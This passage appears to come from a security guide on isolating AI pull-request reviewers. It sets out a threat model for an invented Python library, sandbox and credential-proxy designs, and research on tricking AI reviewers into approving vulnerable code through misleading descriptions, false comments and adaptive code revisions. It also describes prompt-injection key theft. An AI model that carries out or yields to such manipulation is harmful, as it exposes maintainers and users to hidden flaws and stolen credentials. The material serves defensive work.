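| Keys | In containers on the same runner | On the host |
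| The agent's results | Stored for a later job to check and carry out | Returned as a patch, which the host checks file by file |
| Record | Logs from the firewall, proxy and gateway | Signed record that others can check later |

Inside the microVM, the agent has a placeholder instead of each real key. The host swaps in the real key only when the placeholder appears in one chosen header of a request to one of the key's listed sites. It blocks the placeholder elsewhere in traffic it can read, and removes the real key from replies.

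The microVM gets a copy of the project without its `.git` folder or common credential files. If the agent changes a file that could start programs later, such as a CI workflow or an editor task, the host needs explicit permission to apply the change. This would stop several of the routes Pillar found, though a reviewer has no reason to apply a patch.

Ghosh tested the system with 13 scripted checks on a real microVM, and all passed in 28.5 seconds. The checks confirmed, for example, that the microVM had no network card and could not reach the internal address from which cloud machines get credentials. A key worked at its intended site, and the host blocked the placeholder when a script put it in a different header. A separate check confirmed that the system refuses to start without a signer.

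Ghosh also fuzzed the parts that read untrusted data and found nine flaws, all now fixed. The most serious could have sent a real key to the wrong site while the signed record named only the correct one. Even a decrypting proxy designed mainly to protect keys can therefore have serious flaws.

The checks are good evidence that the basic mechanisms work, but each one covers a single case. Ghosh has not yet tested the system with a capable agent trying to escape, or measured how much it slows a job down. Firecracker also runs without the extra confinement its start-up tool can provide.

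The published demonstration is more informative about the record than about the signer's judgement. The signer raised concerns about all 39 connections but allowed every one. The two refusals came from Tracekit Box's own rules about addresses and permitted sites. Other programs under the same user account on the host had access to the signing key, so any of them could have signed a false entry.

Tracekit Box still has some of the gaps in GitHub's design. It does not evaluate what the agent sends to a permitted site. By default, it decrypts HTTPS traffic only to sites that have a key attached, so on other connections it can't detect a different destination inside the encrypted request. Ghosh also warns that Go's package service fetches code from other sites on request, so an agent could use it to pass data to an unlisted domain.

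A reviewer that returns only comments can get much of the same network protection from Anthropic's hardened container, but the signed record is harder to replace. After Kudelski's attack on CodeRabbit, a signed list of every outgoing connection would have given outsiders something to check.

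## A worked threat model for a pull request from a stranger

A threat model is a written account of what an attacker controls, what the attacker might want, and what defenses are in place. The example is Saltmarsh, an invented Python library that predicts tides. Three volunteers maintain it on GitHub and publish it on PyPI, the main registry of Python packages. They receive about 40 pull requests a month, mostly from forks. They want an AI reviewer to read each change, run the tests and post comments before a maintainer looks at the change.

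The stranger can open any number of pull requests and reply to the reviewer's comments. Because the reviewer's configuration is public, the stranger can also run a private copy of the reviewer and practise attacks on it. The stranger cannot push to the repository or log in to the project's machines.

### What the stranger controls

| Input | What runs or reads it | Who uses the result |
| --- | --- | --- |
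| Changed lines of code | The tests run them, and the model reads them | The model, the maintainers and, after a merge, every user |
| Tests and test data | The test runner | The model, which reads the log |
| File names | Scripts, linters and the program that assembles the prompt | The model and anyone who opens the log |
| Symbolic links (files that point to other files) | Any program that opens them | The model, which may receive a file from outside the project |
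| Web links | The model, if it has a web tool, or a person's browser | The model and the maintainers |
| Lock file, which lists the exact version of each dependency | The package installer | The tests, and later the project's developers |
| Build and linter settings | Build tools and linters, some of which load code from them | The model, which reads their output |
| Agent instructions, such as `AGENTS.md` | The reviewing program | The model, which may obey them |
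| Title, description, commit messages and replies | The model | The maintainers |

Saltmarsh can make some of these harmless before the review starts. It tells Git to write each symbolic link as a small text file, so that no later program can follow the link to a password file. It takes agent instructions and linter settings from the default branch, and the stranger's versions appear only in the diff. Its scripts never paste file names into shell commands. Saltmarsh can't make the code and tests harmless in advance, because the job is to run them.

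### What is worth protecting

Saltmarsh's code is public, so an attacker gains nothing by copying it. The maintainers list these things instead:

- the ability to change the code or publish a release, which would reach every user
- the model key and the GitHub token
- security reports that the maintainers have not yet published
- other contributors' reviews
- the model budget and the maintainers' time
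- the verdict on the pull request

### Assume that everything inside is hostile

Suppose Saltmarsh first puts the code, tests, agent and keys in one container with internet access. Hostile tests can then read the model key and a GitHub token and send both to the attacker.

A stronger container would not help much, because the keys would still be inside it. *Your AI Agent Will Run Untrusted Code. Now What?* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) compares 14 sandboxes for coding agents and concludes that the choice depends on what a team is isolating itself from and what it puts inside the sandbox.

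The maintainers therefore ask which step needs each item. The tests need code and packages, but no keys and no network. The model call needs a key, but a credential proxy can add it. Posting needs a GitHub token but none of the stranger's code. The maintainers therefore split the work into six small parts on two rented machines. The host runs the isolated environments without any credentials, which are kept on a separate key server that never runs the stranger's code.

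| Part | Files | Network | Credentials |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fetcher, on the host | Write `/jobs` | `github.com:443`, `api.github.com:443` | None |
| Package downloader, in a container on the host | Read `/job/lockfile`; write `/packages` | `pypi.org:443`, `files.pythonhosted.org:443` | None |
| Test virtual machine, on the host | Read `/src`, `/packages`; write `/work`, `/tmp` | None | None |
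| Reader, in a container on the host | Read `/review/diff.txt`, `/review/src`, `/review/test-log.txt`, `/rules`; write `/tmp`, `/out/review.json` | The model proxy, port 8443 | None |
| Model proxy, on the key server | Write its usage log | `api.anthropic.com:443`, for `POST /v1/messages` only | Model key |
| Poster, on the key server | Read `review.json`; write a private log | `api.github.com:443` | Key of a GitHub App with permission to write to pull requests, installed only on Saltmarsh |

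Each isolated part can also read the programs in its own image. Controls outside each environment enforce the allowlists, as in GitHub's design, so hostile code inside cannot edit the lists.

The allowlist contains only addresses the review needs. The downloader needs two for PyPI, which lists packages at one address and stores them at another. The downloader runs only if the pull request changes the lock file, and it accepts only prebuilt packages, because Python's installer may run a source package's build script just to find out what the package requires. If the lock file names a package on another site, the download fails and a maintainer has to investigate.

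The path in the proxy's entry doesn't restrict requests enough, because a permitted request could still trigger a web search by the provider. The proxy therefore accepts requests for only one model, rejects any that use tools run by the provider, and allows at most 40 calls per review. The poster has permission to submit comments and reviews but not to change code. Because this permission also allows formal approvals, the poster's program submits only comments.

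With these lists in place, the maintainers again assume the worst and write down what the attacker has:

- In the test virtual machine: a copy of public code, two processors for 15 minutes, and complete control of the test log.
- In the reader: the same code, Saltmarsh's review rules, 40 model calls, and complete control of the draft review.
- On the host, after an escape: control of every review until the maintainers rebuild the machine, and a connection to the model proxy.

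None of these gives the attacker a GitHub token, a publishing credential or an unpublished security report. Saltmarsh rebuilds the host every night. It also limits daily spending on the model key so that one attacker can't use up the month's budget.

The proxy and poster handle the attacker's data on the machine that has the keys, so a programming error in either would do the most damage. Both should be short programs that accept only strictly formatted input. The poster, for example, accepts at most ten plain-text comments, each attached to a line that the diff changes.

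### Three reviewers under two sets of rules

Saltmarsh could choose a simpler reviewer. One kind sends only the diff to a model without tools, and another lets the model read a checkout but not run anything. Two published sets of rules help compare these simpler reviewers with the full design.

Microsoft's advice on AI workflows is based on Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025). The rule covers three properties of an agent: (A) it processes untrustworthy input, (B) it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and (C) it can change state or communicate externally. Under the rule, an agent that needs all three in one session should not run without supervision, such as a person approving its actions. Meta intends the rule to apply until somebody can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection.

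| | Diff only, no tools | Reads a checkout | Builds and tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Runs the stranger's code | No | No, if no tool loads the project's settings | Yes |
| What a successful attacker controls | The review | The review, and which of the available files the model reads | The review, the test log and a temporary machine |
| Flaws it is likely to miss | Those that depend on unchanged files | Those that show only when the code runs | Those that no test reaches |
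| Properties at Saltmarsh | A and C | A and C | A and C |
| What would add B | Private code in the diff | A secret in the checkout | A key in the environment, or access to an internal network |

All three reviewers satisfy Meta's rule because the code is public and the keys are stored elsewhere. The rule does not distinguish a model that reads one diff from a machine that runs hostile programs.

*Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, from NVIDIA's AI Red Team, is more specific. It lists three mandatory and six recommended controls, mainly for agents on developers' computers. The table applies them to the three reviewers.

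| Control | Diff only, no tools | Reads a checkout | Builds and tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mandatory: limit egress | Model and comments only | Model proxy only | No network for the tests |
| Mandatory: block writes outside the workspace | No writing tools | Read-only code | Writable folders exist only in memory |
| Mandatory: block writes to configuration files | No writing tools | Read-only code | Not possible in the test folder, which Saltmarsh discards |
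| Recommended: block reads outside the workspace | No reading tools | Listed files only | Listed files only |
| Recommended: sandbox everything the agent starts | Nothing to start | Whole agent in a container | Tests in a virtual machine, agent in a container |
| Recommended: use a separate kernel | Little benefit | Optional | Needed for the tests |
| Recommended: ask a person about every exception | Refuse instead | Refuse instead | Refuse instead |
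| Recommended: keep secrets away from the agent | Key in the proxy | Key in the proxy | Key in the proxy |
| Recommended: clear out the sandbox regularly | Nothing to clear | After each review | After each review |

The two sets of rules differ on network access. One of Meta's examples is a research assistant that has no private data and may contact any website from its sandbox. NVIDIA makes egress limits mandatory even then, partly because an open connection lets an attacker explore the machine remotely. NVIDIA's position suits Saltmarsh better because Saltmarsh's tests do not need the internet, and hostile tests could use an open connection to attack other people's sites from the project's address.

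NVIDIA and Meta also disagree about secrets. NVIDIA only recommends keeping them away from the agent, so a reviewer could meet all of NVIDIA's mandatory controls while holding a real key and posting public comments. Under Meta's rule, the same reviewer has all three properties and cannot run unattended. Meta's position on secrets is better, because Aonan Guan's "Comment and Control" attacks stole keys through comments and logs that the agents had permission to write. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, Google responded by adding protective instructions to its agent's prompt but left the agent's tools unchanged. Under Meta's rule, that agent still had all three properties.

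NVIDIA's control on configuration files stops an agent from changing them, but a stranger's pull request may already contain hostile ones. NVIDIA lists malicious hooks and MCP commands among the risks that remain after the mandatory controls. Saltmarsh avoids these risks by taking all such settings from its default branch.

Neither set of rules covers the content of the review. Meta says its rule does not prevent misinformation in an agent's response, which it classes as a less serious result of prompt injection. NVIDIA's guidance leaves the user to deal with manipulated output. That may be reasonable for a general coding agent, but the only reason to run a reviewer is its output.

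### How a stranger can change the verdict

A stranger can try to persuade the AI reviewer to approve a harmful change without escaping its sandbox. In *When AI Agrees Too Much*, Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026) took 33 published vulnerabilities from 20 projects that use Claude Code or CodeRabbit. They undid each fix and submitted the vulnerable code to private copies of the projects' review systems. When the description was neutral, the reviewers rejected 29 of the 33 changes. Stock phrases that claimed authority or correctness did not help the attacker, and sometimes made the reviewer suspicious.

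The researchers then had a language model write a detailed justification and revise it after each rejection, up to ten times. All 17 pull requests eventually got past Claude Code, and 15 of 16 got past CodeRabbit, at an average cost of less than $2 a round. Four of these 32 successful attempts had already passed with the neutral description, three of them because of a bug in CodeRabbit, so the misleading text accounts for the other 28. When the researchers removed descriptions, commit messages and code comments, the AI reviewers caught all 28.

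Some pull request descriptions mislead AI reviewers more often than others. *SEVRA-BENCH* (Melo, Fogliato and colleagues, 2026) paired reversed security fixes with 15 kinds of description and had eight AI reviewers assess each of 1,062 pull requests once. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5 rejected roughly 70% or more under every kind of description, while weaker models rejected fewer than 40% under the most effective ones. Claims that reviewers could not check, such as an earlier approval, misled them more often than claims that the diff contradicted. The absolute rates are somewhat pessimistic because the benchmark kept only pull requests that had fooled at least one of two small models.

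False comments in the code can have the same effect. *ALIBI* (Wu and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) tested four vulnerability detectors built on small or older models, including GPT-4o. The false comments hid more than 90% of 125 flaws from each detector, although the flaws remained visible in the code.

Newer reviewers resist misleading text much better, but an attacker can also change the code. *Adaptive Code Revision Attacks on AI Pull Request Reviewers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI attacker against reviewers that could run code. The attacker fixed each problem the reviewer reported while keeping another route to the vulnerability open. An attack succeeded only if the reviewer approved the change within five rounds and an exploit still worked on the approved version. For comparison, the paper also tested the methods of the three earlier papers on the same 159 vulnerabilities.

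| What the attacker could change | Success against Claude Sonnet 5 | Success against GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code comments | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Description, with five separate attempts | 4.4% | 1.3% |
| Description, revised after each rejection | 8.2% | 1.3% |
| Code, revised after each rejection | 20.8% | 15.7% |
| Code, description and replies | 44.0% | Not tested |

In one case, a reviewer objected that a file server let visitors reach files outside its public folder. The attacker added the check the reviewer asked for, and the reviewer approved the change. But the server still followed symbolic links out of the folder.

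Revised descriptions worked in 32 of 33 cases in March but in only 13 of 159 against Sonnet 5 in October. The October reviewers used newer models and could test the code, and the attacker had fewer rounds. The two experiments also used different vulnerabilities, so they do not show how much of the improvement came from the models.

An attacker can also spread a malicious change over several pull requests. *PRWeaver* (Wang, Cheng and Xie, 2026) tested six combinations of reviewer and model against 208 attacks built on ten real projects. The reviewers detected 42% to 79% of the attacks when each arrived in one pull request. Splitting the attacks up made little difference alone, but detection fell to 29% to 69% when each piece came with a genuine change and a description that plausibly explained both.

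Detection fell most when the model had to review many changes at once. Three reviewers detected 50% to 60% of attacks when they examined each pull request separately, but only 16% to 22% when they examined the attacks together with 24 harmless changes. Some failures were errors of judgement. One reviewer correctly described two changes that weakened a login feature, but classified them as deliberate trade-offs and reported no security problem.

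### Making the verdict harder to manipulate

Gong and colleagues tried several defences on the 33 code-revision attacks that had fooled Sonnet 5, again giving the attacker five rounds. Telling the reviewer to check the root cause of each vulnerability worked best, stopping 23 attacks and letting ten through. Making it inspect the whole diff again each round stopped 22, requiring a static analyser stopped 20, and switching to the newer Claude Fable 5.1 stopped 18. None of these defences led the reviewer to reject the developers' genuine fixes.

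The researchers also recommend withholding the location and explanation of security problems. An attacker who learned only the verdict succeeded in 11.9% of cases, compared with 20.8% with full feedback. But withholding feedback would also make it harder for honest contributors to fix their code. Gong and colleagues cite a study in which coding agents repaired 21% of their rejected patches when given an explanation, but only 8% when given just the verdict. At Saltmarsh, withholding feedback would do little to stop the stranger, who can get full explanations from a private copy of the reviewer.

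Saltmarsh instead reviews every pull request in two fresh sessions. In the first, the model gets the code and test log without the title, description or commit messages, and looks for the root cause of any weakness. In the second, it gets the description and checks whether the code supports each claim in it. The second session can add findings but cannot remove any. Both sessions keep the code comments because, as Wu and Nita-Rotaru note, comments help models find vulnerabilities. False comments therefore remain a risk, as do code changes that fix only the reported problem.

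### What a comment can carry out

The review can also carry data out of the isolated environment. Saltmarsh's reader has no secrets, so a hostile comment could reveal little beyond public code and the project's review rules.

If a company used the same design for private code, its reviewer would have property B. Meta would then require either that a person approve each comment or that the company limit who can receive it. A comment visible only to people with access to the code would meet the second condition.

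If the model finds a flaw in Saltmarsh's code that the pull request doesn't change, a public comment would reveal it to attackers before a fix exists. The poster therefore publishes only comments on changed lines and puts the rest in a log for the maintainers.

The maintainers might also want to know whether a change touches a flaw in one of their unpublished security reports. Meta allows an agent to gain access to private data partway through a session if it permanently loses the ability to communicate. Saltmarsh could apply this by posting the public review, cutting the agent off from the poster, and then giving the agent the reports. The agent's answer would go only to the maintainers.

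### Datadog's detector

Datadog uses a model to flag pull requests that may be malicious, not to approve them. *Detecting malicious pull requests at scale with LLMs* (Lamb, Hamsen and colleagues) describes the system, BewAIre, which covers nearly 10,000 pull requests a week. For each one, a model reads the diff along with details such as the author and repository type, labels the change benign or malicious, and explains why. A malicious label alerts a security engineer. The article does not describe any automatic block on merging.

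BewAIre splits very large diffs into pieces and flags the whole pull request if it classifies any piece as malicious. This makes it harder to hide a hostile file among thousands of harmless lines. BewAIre could still miss an attack spread across several pieces that each look harmless.

On a test set of several hundred pull requests, BewAIre was more than 99.3% accurate. This is weak evidence that it catches malicious changes, because a system that labelled everything benign would also score well if few of the examples were malicious. Its balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on malicious and benign changes, was above 93.5%. Even if BewAIre made no mistakes on benign changes, it must have caught at least 87% of the malicious ones, but it may have missed about one in eight.

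Datadog also reports that it reduced the false positive rate from over 10% to 0.03%, or about three false alarms in 10,000 pull requests. A test set of several hundred is too small to measure a rate that low, so the figure may come from the months when Datadog's security teams checked every alert by hand.

These results are consistent with the experiments on manipulation, because BewAIre looks for signs of malicious intent, such as code that steals credentials, while most of the experiments used vulnerabilities that could pass for ordinary mistakes.

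### When a verdict may gate a merge

At Saltmarsh, an unfavourable verdict from the AI reviewer can hold a pull request until a maintainer overrides it. If the verdict is wrong, an honest contributor waits longer. A favourable verdict should not merge a stranger's change or count as a required approval, because the attacker wants approval. The strongest attack on Sonnet 5 obtained approval for 44% of the vulnerabilities.

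Automatic merging would also break the Rule of Two, because the reviewer would process a stranger's text, control what enters the published code, and change the repository. Giving the merge credential to a separate program would not help if that program merged whatever the reviewer approved.

Alexopoulos and colleagues go further and suggest that projects could, for now, remove AI security reviews of untrusted contributions from their automated pipelines, because a clean result may create false confidence. Saltmarsh can keep the findings and reduce this risk by reporting a clean result as "no findings" instead of "approved" or "secure". Maintainers still read every change from a stranger, and a fixed rule requires two of them to approve changes to the lock file, build settings or agent instructions, regardless of the model's output.

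Before letting the reviewer's unfavourable verdicts hold merges, Saltmarsh should run it silently on a few hundred old pull requests and count the false alarms. The rate is hard to predict. In a preliminary test by Alexopoulos and colleagues, five of six models raised an alarm on at least 88% of files in which developers had already fixed the known vulnerability, though about a quarter of the alarms the researchers checked pointed to other, genuine bugs. In the experiment by Gong and colleagues, however, the reviewers approved every genuine fix.

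### Testing the boundary

NVIDIA advises organisations to check regularly that their sandboxes work as expected. Saltmarsh's maintainers do this with their own test pull request, whose code looks for fake secrets and tries to reach forbidden destinations.

| What the maintainers plant or try | Expected result |
| --- | --- |
| A fake key in the host's environment variables and home folder | It appears in no test log, draft review or comment |
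| A symbolic link to a fake secret outside the project | The reader receives the text of the link, not the secret |
| A connection to the project's own web server, by name and by numeric address | The server records no visit |
| A lookup of an unlisted name in a domain the project owns | The domain's DNS server records no query |
| A connection to the internal address where cloud machines get credentials | No answer |
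| A request to the model proxy for a web search, another model or a 41st call | The proxy refuses |
| A marker file that one review leaves behind | The next review cannot find it |
| A fake secret inside the reader, once as a key and once as an ordinary sentence | The maintainers learn what the poster would let through |

The maintainers check for leaks at the receiving end, because an error message inside the sandbox does not prove that nothing left it. They also open the boundary on purpose in a spare copy and confirm that the tests detect the leak, since a broken test would otherwise look like a pass. The fake secret written as a sentence imitates the private README that leaked in the GitLost attack.

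The reviewer's verdict needs testing as well. Saltmarsh can undo some of its own old security fixes in a private copy, as the researchers did, and submit the reversals with both honest and misleading descriptions. The share the reviewer misses gives the maintainers a rough idea of how much to rely on it. An attacker who adapts to the reviewer will probably get a larger share past it.

The tests run every week and after each change to an image or an allowlist.

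### When to reopen the model

A passing test confirms only the boundary that the maintainers wrote down. They need to go through the whole threat model again if:

- the reader gets a new tool, MCP server or network destination, even temporarily
- a secret, private file or shared cache enters any of the isolated parts
- the model provider adds a feature to a type of request that the proxy already permits
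- Saltmarsh starts to review private code, or to run other projects' reviews on the same host
- a fake secret turns up where it should not be, or somebody publishes an escape from software that Saltmarsh uses
- another program begins to act on the reviewer's comments

The last change is easy to overlook because it doesn't alter the reviewer. If the maintainers add a coding agent that fixes whatever the comments mention, a stranger can influence the instructions given to an agent that can write to the repository.

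Switching to a new model is a smaller change. The maintainers have to repeat the verdict tests, but the file, network and credential lists can stay the same, because they are already designed for a hostile model.
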